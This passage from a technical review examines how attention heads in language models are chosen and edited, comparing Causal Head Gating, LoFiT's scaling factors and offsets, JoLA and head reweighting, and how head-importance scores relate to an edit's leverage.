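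The gates closed on only about 10% of the heads. In GPT-Neo most of these were in later layers, while in BLOOM they were spread throughout. Sia and colleagues conclude that these models, unlike models trained only to translate, have no small group of specialised translation heads. That goes a bit further than the experiment allows, because it doesn't show how many heads the models could lose before translation broke down. They picked $\lambda = 0.01$ because it gave the best translations on validation data, and a larger penalty would presumably have closed more heads. The lack of retraining may also help explain the difference from Voita's results.

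They also trained gates with no penalty, which amounts to rescaling every head to improve translation. The results show why side effects need measuring. When trained on English-to-French translation without examples in the prompt, these gates raised English-to-Portuguese BLEU from 6.7 to 15.7 when the prompt again had no examples, but lowered it from 25.9 to 19.6 when the prompt had five. Gates trained with the penalty changed these scores much less, to 8.6 and 25.8.

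### Causal Head Gating

In a frozen model, a gate close to 1 is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the head may make no difference, in which case the gate had no reason to move from where it started. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, dealt with this by pushing the gates in both directions. They froze four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained one gate between 0 and 1 per head, minimising

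$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \text{logit}(G_h)$$

where $y$ is the correct text for prompt $x$, and logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped to keep the penalty small next to the loss. This penalty acts on the value of each gate and doesn't count open gates. A positive $\lambda$ pulls gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pulls them towards 0.

They first trained the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then trained two further versions from that starting point, $G^+$ with the pull towards 1 and $G^-$ with the pull towards 0. A gate should move with both pulls if its head doesn't matter for the task, but with only one if it does.

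| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | task gets worse |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | task gets better |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | no change |

Unlike the mask-gradient score, these scores separate heads that help from heads that hurt, which is useful for an editor.

More than 60% of heads were classified as irrelevant (a score of at least 0.5) on questions about syntax and common sense. About a quarter were classified as facilitating on those questions, compared with 52.6% on maths problems.

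Nam and colleagues checked the scores by going down the ranking for each role, switching heads on and off, and comparing the log-probability of the correct answer. It fell when they removed facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant ones, and rose for interfering ones until none were left to remove. This is reassuring, but they ran the test with the $G^+$ gates applied, which had already turned down the interfering heads, so it is weaker evidence of what removing a head would do in the ungated model.

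The other check used causal mediation analysis, which tests a specific idea about what a head does. For example, a prompt may list words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of a new word. Nam and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, then copied in one head's output from the unshuffled prompt. If the model's answer recovers, that head carries information about the task. Heads that passed such tests had much higher facilitation scores than other heads, both on six word tasks of this kind ($p < 10^{-8}$) and on tasks with abstract patterns ($p < 10^{-15}$). For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, because a head could look facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another.

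That instability is the most important finding for anyone editing heads. Nam and colleagues repeated the training with 10 random seeds for each model and task. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range over the four models.

| Task | In all 10 runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
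| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

For syntax, roughly 70% of heads look necessary in at least one run, but hardly any do in every run. Interfering heads are even less stable, with at most 1.3% appearing in all runs. The distribution of scores, however, was almost the same across models. It therefore appears fairly predictable how many heads a task needs, but not which ones.

Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Interchangeable heads would produce this pattern, because the pull towards 0 can close either of two such heads without hurting performance as long as the other stays open. The closed head is then labelled "irrelevant", even though it could do the job. Unreliable training of the gates could also produce some of the spread, and the share of stable heads alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations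 apart.

Either way, a top-$K$ list from one run is a poor guide to where to edit. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that several runs may be necessary. Heads that facilitate in every run probably have no substitute, so they are the natural choice for zeroing. Taking every head that facilitates in at least one run would also include the substitutes, but it would select most of the model's heads.

Nam and colleagues also used gates as the edit itself. They looked at two abilities in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, following a written instruction and working out a task from ten examples, and trained a single set of gates to keep one and destroy the other. They trained on five word tasks and tested on a sixth. When the test task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to destroy instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only from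 98% to 92%. The opposite edit cut accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but it also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Across the six tasks, learning from examples held up on four when it was the ability they meant to keep, and following instructions held up on three. Because the gates choose the heads and rescale them in the same step, these results don't show whether another kind of edit to the same heads would work as well.

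## Learned scaling factors in localized fine-tuning

Causal Head Gating used one set of gates both to choose heads and to edit them. LoFiT, Yin and colleagues' localized fine-tuning method, separates these steps. It first learns scaling factors for every head in the model on a target task and uses them only to choose a few heads. It then trains a different kind of edit at those heads.

### Step one: rescaling every head

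Each head $h$ gets a scaling factor $A_h$ with one number for every coordinate of its output, which makes 128 numbers per head in Llama 2-7B. At every token position, the output becomes

$$z_h \leftarrow (1 + A_h) \odot z_h$$

A value of 0.2 in $A_h$ makes the matching coordinate of $z_h$ 20% larger, −1 removes it, and anything below −1 flips its sign. The factors start at random values around 0, and all the model's own weights stay frozen. Training then minimises

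$$L_{\text{task}}(A) + \lambda \sum_h \lVert A_h \rVert_1$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on examples of the target task and $\lVert A_h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $A_h$. When training ends, the score of a head is the norm (length) of $A_h$, and the $K$ heads with the highest scores go on to step two.

At the start of training, this procedure is closely related to the mask gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to coordinate $k$ of $A_h$, taken at $A = 0$, is

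$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,k}} = \sum_t z_{t,k}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,k}}$$

and adding these slopes over all coordinates gives exactly the derivative with respect to the head's mask. If the task would benefit from a larger value in one coordinate and a smaller value in another, the two slopes can cancel in the mask gradient, but both changes add to the norm of $A_h$.

Training also averages the signed slopes over examples. This average would be useless for pruning because it is close to zero at a minimum of the training loss. The frozen model in LoFiT has usually not reached a minimum on the target task, so the signed average is informative here.

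The L1 penalty works as a threshold. At a minimum of the objective, a coordinate of $A_h$ can be 0 only if the slope of the task loss there is no steeper than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a slope of −0.002 is steep enough to move the coordinate away from 0, but a slope of −0.0005 is not.

### Step two: training offsets at the chosen heads

LoFiT then discards the scaling factors and learns an offset $v_h$ for each of the $K$ heads, changing the head's output to $z_h + v_h$. It initializes the offsets randomly and trains them on the same examples as the factors, again with the rest of the model frozen. At inference, it adds the same offset at every token, including generated tokens.

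The finished edit to 96 heads in Llama 2-7B consists of 96 × 128 = 12,288 numbers. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, used 4.19 million in the same comparison.

### Working settings

Yin and colleagues set $K$, the number of heads to edit, to about 3% of heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B) or about 10% (48, 96 and 160). Accuracy rose with $K$ until it levelled off at 10–20% of heads. They think that smaller sets have too few trainable parameters to learn the task well. If so, the best $K$ depends on how many parameters the offsets need and doesn't measure how many heads the task involves.

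They compared LoFiT with other fine-tuning methods on seven tasks, and used three of these to study the choice of heads:

- TruthfulQA, with 326 training questions.
- CLUTRR, with 300 training questions about how two characters in a short story are related.
- MQuAKE, with 134 training questions that ask the model to imagine a changed fact and reason from it.

The penalty $\lambda$ was between 0.0005 and 0.005. For these three tasks, training went through the data five times in batches of eight, or roughly 85 to 205 updates. Yin and colleagues released code that runs both steps and the evaluation from a single script per dataset, on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

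For CLUTRR and MQuAKE, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the correct answer. For TruthfulQA, it is the direct preference optimisation loss, which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the true one relative to the false one. This loss was chosen because Li and colleagues had found ordinary fine-tuning ineffective on this dataset.

LoFiT works well as an edit on these tasks. With 32 heads edited, Llama 2-7B answered 58.1% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 28.4% before the edit and 33.4% with ITI. The side effects also look small. In the chat version of the model, accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA was 76.5% before editing, 76.7% after training on TruthfulQA with LoFiT, and 72.7% after ITI. But LoFiT edits different heads from ITI and also trains its offsets, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the scaling factors find good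 heads.

### What LoFiT takes from pruning and what it changes

A learned multiplier on each head's output and a penalty that encourages sparsity both come from the pruning literature. The table compares LoFiT's factors with the L0 gates that Voita and colleagues put on a translation model.

| | L0 gate | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | one number between 0 and 1 | one number per coordinate, of any size or sign |
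| The penalty favours | removing the head | leaving the head as it is |
| Loss | the task the model already does | the task the editor wants to improve |
| Other weights | the encoder trains too | frozen |
| A high value means | the head is worth keeping | the head is worth changing |

Suppose that a head is essential for grammar and already works perfectly. An L0 gate stays open on it, because removing it would raise the loss a lot. Its scaling factors stay near 0, because rescaling it doesn't help, so LoFiT doesn't select it. Now suppose that another head harms the target task, so training moves all 128 of its factors to −1, which zeroes its output. Removing this head would lower the loss, yet it gets a norm of $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3 (if the norm is Euclidean). A head whose output training doubles gets the same score.

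The norm of $A_h$ measures how far the factor moved during training, not how much removing the head would hurt performance. Yin and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so coordinates with steep and shallow slopes take steps of similar size. How far a factor moves in 200 updates therefore depends a lot on whether its gradient keeps pointing the same way. It also depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to store $z$.

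### Rescaling and removing the same heads

A method similar to LoFiT's first step allows a comparison between the two quantities. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each head's contribution by $1 + \beta_h$, where $\beta_h$ is a single number that starts at 0. As in LoFiT, the model is frozen and an L1 or L2 penalty keeps the changes small, but here the learned multipliers are the final edit. Llama-3.2-1B requires only 512 of them.

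They trained this model on four text-classification tasks (film reviews, news topics, emotions in tweets and phishing links) and looked for the heads with the largest average change. Most of these heads changed for only one task. One head, for example, had a clearly higher weight just for phishing links, and on that task it attended only to the word "Phishing" among the labelled examples in the prompt. Two other heads got large positive weights on every task.

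Oikarinen and colleagues then set the multipliers of those two heads by hand and left all the others at 1. Average accuracy over the four tasks was 70.68% with the heads unchanged, 66.81% with both removed, and 71.67% with both doubled. In this case the factors did lead to heads that the model depends on, which makes sense because if amplifying a head helps, removing it will often hurt. But removing the pair lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while doubling it raised accuracy by only 1.0, so even for heads that help, the benefit of changing them is a poor estimate of what they already contribute. The test also covers only two heads, both of which got positive weights. A head that training turns down should behave in the opposite way.

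### Why rank by factors and not by offsets

Yin and colleagues found that choosing heads by their scaling factors worked better than choosing them by offsets, even though step two trains offsets. To choose by offsets, they trained one at every head and kept the heads with the longest ones. They hypothesize that scaling factors may prevent overfitting during selection because a factor can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes, while an offset edits the output directly.

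The hypothesis is plausible because an offset can push a head's output in any direction, including directions the head never uses, and with 134 training examples some of those directions will fit the data by chance. The number of parameters can't be the explanation, since it is the same for a factor and an offset on the same head.

Results on head reweighting give only mixed support to the idea that rescaling resists overfitting when data are scarce. With ten training examples, Oikarinen and colleagues' method, which learns one multiplier per head, averaged 74.95% over six tasks and four models, against 68.27% for LoRA. The advantage had disappeared by 100 examples. They also tested IA3, an older method that rescales activations coordinate by coordinate, as LoFiT's first step does, and has hundreds of times more trainable parameters than head reweighting. IA3 averaged 67.88% with ten examples,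 so much of the protection may come from having few parameters, whereas LoFiT learns 131,072 scaling factors in Llama 2-7B. However, these experiments measured only the finished model's accuracy, and a method can overfit its scaling factors and still pick sensible heads.

### Choosing heads during training

In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) object that LoFiT picks heads by how useful it is to rescale them but then adds offsets to them. They also object that $K$ must be set by hand and that the chosen heads can't change once offset training has begun.

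Their method, JoLA, returns to the Hard Concrete gates from pruning. Every head has a scaling vector $m$ and an offset $a$, each with its own gate:

$$z \leftarrow (1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_a a$$

The gates and vectors are trained together, with an L0 penalty on the expected number of open gates. When both of a head's gates are closed, the head works exactly as in the original model. The penalty therefore limits the number of edits to the model, whereas in pruning it limits the number of heads kept.

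Lai and colleagues trained with 200 examples per task. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question.

| Model and test | Unedited | LoFiT | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, commonsense | 53.70 | 56.19 | 70.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 40.00 | 27.76 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, commonsense | 78.65 | 69.93 | 82.40 |
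| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 37.21 | 43.13 | 51.57 |

LoFiT did worse than no edit at all in two of the four rows, far from the results Yin and colleagues report. The set-up probably explains part of the difference. Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the score of a method that needs careful tuning, while Yin and colleagues had tuned LoFiT separately for each model and task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of heads, because JoLA changes the selection, the edit and the training at once.

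In a separate test, Lai and colleagues found that offsets consistently improved performance more than scaling did. This supports training offsets in LoFiT's second step, but it doesn't show whether offsets or scaling factors are better for ranking the heads.

### Which heads LoFiT selects

Yin and colleagues ran the selection with two random seeds per task and counted how many heads the two lists had in common. They call the measure Jaccard similarity, but they divide by $K$, so it is the share of one list that also appears in the other.

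| Share of heads in common | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, two seeds | 88–94% | 91–97% | 90–96% |
| TruthfulQA and MQuAKE | 31% | 19% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA and CLUTRR | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| MQuAKE and CLUTRR | 50% | 16% | 35% |

For a single task, the two lists are nearly identical. Yin and colleagues write that lists for different tasks share less than a third of their heads in every model, but their figures support this for only six of the nine pairs. In Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA and CLUTRR share 10 of 16 heads. The claim holds best in Llama 2-7B, but even there the overlap is well above chance. Two random lists of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share one head on average, and these share four to six. Some heads may be useful to rescale for many tasks, like the two that Oikarinen and colleagues found.

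The agreement between seeds is striking given that Causal Head Gating's lists of necessary heads changed a lot over ten runs. Ten runs are a stricter test than two, but the difference in penalties probably matters too. For example, if a task needs more of what two interchangeable heads both supply, the loss might be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their scaling factors. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda = 0.1$, the objective is lowest when the factors add up to 0.9. The penalty is the same however the 0.9 is divided, and both heads have the same gradient, so if they start at 0 they rise together to 0.45 each, and both make the list in every run. With an L0 penalty, which of the two is kept would instead depend on noise.

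This advantage disappears if the pair already does everything the task requires, because training then doesn't change either factor and LoFiT misses both heads, just as the mask gradient does. Changing the seed changes only the random parts of training, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that a different sample of 300 questions would give the same heads.

The selected heads tend to cluster in a few neighbouring layers. The cluster's position differs between tasks, most clearly in the two Llama models, and between Llama 2 and Gemma. Yin and colleagues compare lists of selected heads using the earth mover distance, which here is the average number of layers that the heads in one list would have to move to match the layers of the other. In Llama 2-7B, this distance is at most 0.12 between seeds and ranges from 2.06 to 4.97 across tasks.

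The separation is less clear in Gemma-7B. The two MQuAKE lists are 2.19 layers apart, not far below the 2.81 between MQuAKE and CLUTRR, even though they share 14 of their 16 heads. The other two heads must account for the whole distance, so they are about 17 layers from their counterparts in a 28-layer model. Most of the list is stable, but changing the seed can replace a head that barely qualifies with one from a completely different part of the model.

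## Why need for the loss and leverage for an edit can differ

The mask gradient, L0 gates and scaling factors all measure what happens when a head's existing output grows, shrinks or disappears. An offset can push the output in a direction the head never uses, so these scores may miss a good place to add one. The derivation below shows when this happens. It combines published formulas from Michel and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, but the argument is new here.

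### Zeroing and offsets to first order

Let $B$ be a number that measures the target behaviour, such as the log-probability of a true answer minus that of a false one. Take a single token position, and let $g$ be the gradient of $B$ with respect to the head output $z$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the output gives

$$B(z + \delta) - B(z) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

Zeroing the head sets $\delta = -z$ and changes $B$ by about $-g \cdot z$. The size of this change, $|g \cdot z|$, is the mask-gradient score with $B$ in place of the loss. It depends only on the part of $g$ that lies along $z$.

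With an offset, the editor chooses the direction. Among all offsets of length $s$, the one that points along $g$ changes $B$ the most, by $s\lVert g \rVert$. The length of $g$ is therefore the head's leverage per unit of offset. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $z$, the two quantities are related by

$$|g \cdot z| = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \, |\cos\theta|$$

Since $|\cos\theta|$ is at most 1, leverage is at least the mask score divided by the length of $z$. A high score therefore guarantees some leverage, but a head with a low score can still have leverage, because $g$ may be nearly perpendicular to $z$. This would be common if $g$ and $z$ were unrelated, since $|\cos\theta|$ averages about 0.07 for random directions in a head with 128 coordinates.

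Most editing methods add the same offset on every example, so their leverage depends on the average gradient. If the gradient $g$ points one way on half the examples and the opposite way on the other half, a fixed offset has no average effect. An offset whose strength varies with the input, like the one Wang and Veitch train, could still work in that case.

### Three heads

The table shows a worked example with three invented heads, each with two coordinates. The scaling gradient is the gradient of $B$ with respect to LoFiT's per-coordinate factors, evaluated at zero, and its entries are $g_k z_k$.

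| Head | $z$ | $g$ | Mask score | Length of scaling gradient | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Head 1 has the highest mask score, and heads 2 and 3 both score zero. But an offset of the same length has five times the effect at head 2 that it has at head 1, and seven times the effect at head 3.

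Scaling factors also miss head 2. Only its second coordinate matters for $B$, and that coordinate is 0, so rescaling doesn't change it. In head 3, the two coordinates push $B$ in opposite directions, so their effects cancel in the mask score but not in the scaling gradient.

### Rotating a head's coordinates

Head 3's good scaling score depends on the coordinates in which the model stores $z$. Suppose we rotate these coordinates by 45 degrees, so that $z$ becomes (1.41, 0) and $g$ becomes (0, −0.71), and undo the rotation in the output projection. For every input, the head still adds the same vector to the residual stream as before. Its mask score is still 0 and its leverage is still 0.71, but its scaling gradient is now (0, 0). LoFiT would probably select head 3 in the original model but skip it in the rotated one, even though both compute the same function.

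*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) rotates the value and output matrices of Llama and Mistral models in this way, because the rotated activations are easier to store at low precision. Running LoFiT on the rotated weights might produce a different list of heads. The difference would probably be smaller than in the example, since exact cancellation is unlikely with 128 coordinates.

Stretching the coordinates also leaves the model's output unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) includes a lemma that allows any change of basis in a head's value space, as long as the output projection undoes it. Doubling $z$ and halving the projection halves $g$. The mask score stays the same, but head 3's leverage falls from 0.71 to 0.35. Comparing leverage between heads therefore requires a measure of offset size that doesn't depend on the head's coordinates. One option is the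 length of $W_O v$, the vector that the offset $v$ adds to the residual stream.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling a trained model's matrices can change which heads are pruned, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Kim ranked heads by the length of the gradient with respect to their weights, before and after rescaling. In the median of 66 single-layer tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, pruning 22 heads from a sentiment classifier left 50.92% accuracy when the ranking used the original weights and 94.84% when it used the rescaled weights, although the two lists differed in only four heads.

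Many of these rescalings were deliberately large, and the public models Kim examined were already fairly well balanced. With mild rescaling, an average of 79% of one model's top three heads stayed in the top three. Rescaling doesn't change the mask gradient because the two scale factors cancel in $g \cdot z$. Guo and Sheridan's pruning score is still affected because it includes the gradient for the value matrix but not the one for the output projection.

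### Leverage at sites the model hardly uses

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide evidence that trained edits can change a model's answer at sites where the model itself does little. They ran a model on one input, replaced part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and measured how far the answer moved. They copied either the whole state at a site in the residual stream or only its component along one direction, which they had trained to produce the second input's answer.

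They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore move the answer further than the whole only if the rest moves it back, as happens with the two coordinates of head 3. On film reviews, copying only a trained direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Trained directions also had a larger effect than the whole state at most sites earlier in the network, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

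Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding larger effects. LoFiT's offsets are usually trained on cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that produced the excess, so a successful offset is weak evidence that the model normally uses that head for the task. However, the experiment used residual-stream sites, not single heads, so it doesn't show how common the excess is among heads.

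### The loss, the behaviour and the sign

So far $g$ has been the gradient of the behaviour, but in pruning research it is the gradient of the general loss, and the two can be completely different.

The angle between gradients also determines how much leverage an editor can use. Suppose an edit should leave unchanged some other measure $S$, such as the loss on another task, whose gradient at the same head is $g_S$. To first order, the best permitted offset points along the part of $g$ perpendicular to $g_S$. For $g = (0.5, 0)$, all of the leverage remains if $g_S = (0, 0.3)$, and none remains if $g_S = (0.3, 0)$.

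Small edits should raise the loss on ordinary text only slightly. In GPT-2, adding a fixed offset at every token is equivalent to changing the bias of the output projection. As with the masks, the average slope with respect to this bias is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so damage starts with the second-order term. Doubling a small offset then doubles its benefit but quadruples the damage. Llama models have no such bias, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly.

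The absolute value in the pruning score also hides whether a head raises or lowers $B$. This is a serious problem when zeroing or amplifying heads, but it matters much less when adding offsets, because the editor can choose each offset's direction.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers often make up for part of what a removed head did. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5, through the residual stream, to the logit of the correct next token (the token's raw score before conversion to a probability). Replacing the head's output would lower the logit by about 0.5 if later layers didn't compensate. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts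 of the network have made up the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed such self-repair. It was usually partial and varied a lot between tokens, and on some tokens the correct answer's logit rose. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found that when they removed a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could teach it to cope with missing parts.

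Some of the repair happens without backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

Backup heads do exist, though. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help write "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

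Scores computed on the intact model are poor at finding these backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their best gradient-based score reached 67%. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. A gradient score did almost as well when they compared its values before and after the removal, so the main problem was probably scoring only the intact model.

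It is less clear whether later layers also resist offsets. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components oppose the signal all the time rather than switching on after a removal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying statements as true or false. They shifted the activation of one or two key neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

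If that account is right, $g$ already includes the compensation, because backpropagation runs through the later layers. A head whose direct effect of 0.5 met 0.3 of opposition would get a mask score near 0.2. An offset that strengthened the same signal would meet the same opposition, but an offset in another direction might meet none. The main experiments started from feed-forward neurons, but seven of the ten attention heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small behaved the same way.

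### When the rankings should agree

If the edit zeroes heads or multiplies each by a single number, the signed mask gradient of $B$ is exactly the edit's first-order effect. It should then be a good guide to which heads to edit, if few of them have backups. The mask gradient of the general loss is a much less reliable guide.

Choi and colleagues prove a related bound, which is that zeroing heads raises the loss by at most the sum of their scores plus a term that grows with the square of the heads' outputs. But their explicit value for that term assumes head outputs reach the prediction through one linear map, which isn't true of a model with many layers. The bound also doesn't cover offsets.

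For offsets, the mask score of $B$ can still rank heads well if the product $\lVert z \rVert\,|\cos\theta|$ is similar across heads, because the score is then roughly proportional to leverage. The derivation does not show how often this holds in real models, so it has to be tested experimentally.

### Large edits and interacting heads

First-order estimates become less accurate as edits grow. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $\delta$ is the change to the output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $B$ with respect to that output. They found that most of the error comes from nonlinear responses in the later network. In three model families, the curvature from the later network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the edited component, and the two were almost uncorrelated,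 so examining the component alone can't show whether the estimate is reliable. Computing the error term takes about three times the compute of a single backward pass, so Zhang and Wang suggest doing it only for heads whose estimates look unreliable.

Curvature can reverse the ranking of two heads as the edit gets larger. Suppose an offset of length $s$ changes $B$ by $0.5s - 0.25s^2$ at one head and by $0.3s$ at another. The first head has more leverage and is the better choice for small edits, but the second is better once $s$ exceeds 0.8. At $s = 2$, the edit at the first head leaves $B$ unchanged.

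Editing several heads at once adds a term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij} \delta_j$ for each pair. With 48 heads there are 1,128 pairs, and ranking heads by individual leverage leaves out all of these terms. For example, if many heads push the same later component, that component may stop responding after the first few. LoFiT trains its scaling factors at all heads together, so they reflect some interactions between rescalings, but the offsets that replace the scaling factors may interact differently.

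## Comparing selection rules while the training method stays fixed

Testing whether one selection rule picks better heads than another requires making the same edit at both sets of heads. Yin and colleagues did this for LoFiT. They selected about 3% of a model's heads by each of five rules, trained offsets at the selected heads in the same way each time, and measured accuracy on held-out questions. Three rules ranked individual heads by LoFiT's scaling factors, by the norms of offsets trained at every head, or by the accuracy of ITI's probes. The fourth was random selection from the whole model. For the fifth, they trained one probe per layer on the combined outputs of its heads, then edited every head in the layer with the most accurate probe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

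| Model and task | Unedited | Whole layer | Random heads | Offset norms | ITI probes | Scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 46.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 71.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
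| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 31.5 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 85.6 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| Mean | 38.5 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Scaling factors have the highest mean, 4.0 points above random heads and 1.5 above ITI's probes. They are best or tied for best in six of the nine rows. The results don't fully support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that choosing heads by scaling factors or probes is consistently better than picking them at random or editing a whole layer. On CLUTRR, random heads beat ITI's probes in all three models, and on MQuAKE, editing the whole layer worked best for Gemma-7B.

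The selection rules differ most on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B. Choosing heads by scaling factor gave 56.7% and choosing them at random gave 54.3%, but choosing by offset norm gave only 40.1%, and editing the whole layer barely improved on the unedited model. Without these results, offset norms would average 73.6%, about the same as ITI's probes (73.8%) and more than two points above random heads (71.3%). So the evidence that offset norms are hardly better than random selection comes mostly from one model on one task.

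The learning rate may explain part of that result. Yin and colleagues list one rate, found by grid search, for each model and task, so they presumably used the same rate for all five sets of heads. For this row it was 0.02, the highest value on their list. If they tuned it on the heads that scaling factors select, the other sets may have done worse partly because the rate didn't suit them.

The results are also noisy. The scaling-factor results are averages over two random seeds, and the other columns probably are too. If so, each row has only two draws of random heads, which is too few to tell how much random sets vary. The test sets are also small. CLUTRR has 450 questions, so an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The three best rules on that task average between 88.2% and 88.7%, so they are effectively tied.

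Yin and colleagues also tried drawing the same number of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from important layers. Both worked worse than drawing uniformly from all heads, though the paper gives no figures. This is mild evidence that a head's value for editing depends on more than its layer.

### How much selection adds to training

Training offsets at random heads raises mean accuracy from 38.5% to 69.4%. Choosing the heads by scaling factors instead raises it to 73.4%, so random heads give almost nine tenths of the total gain. Compared with random heads, choosing by scaling factors adds 6.4 points on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on MQuAKE and 0.5 on CLUTRR.

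The choice of edit matters far more than the choice of heads. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B scored 33.4% with ITI's own untrained offsets and 57.1% with trained offsets at heads chosen by the same probes. Using scaling factors to choose the heads instead added only one more point.

It's also possible to skip selection. Yin and colleagues ran RED, a fine-tuning method that learns both scaling factors and offsets, on all attention heads. RED averages 74.2% on the same nine combinations of model and task, compared with 74.7% for LoFiT when it edits 10% of heads. Selection therefore reduces the number of parameters (LoFiT's finished edit has about a twentieth as many as RED's) but doesn't seem to improve accuracy much.

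Choosing heads well may reduce side effects. After training on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5% on three other question sets with LoFiT and 57.9% with RED, compared with 60.0% before training. But LoFiT may have scored higher than RED simply because it makes a smaller edit. Yin and colleagues did not report side effects for the other selection rules, so these results don't show whether editing well-chosen heads causes fewer side effects than editing random ones.

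### Heads chosen for another task

In a second test, Yin and colleagues swapped the lists of selected heads between tasks. For example, they trained offsets for TruthfulQA at the heads they had selected for MQuAKE using scaling factors.

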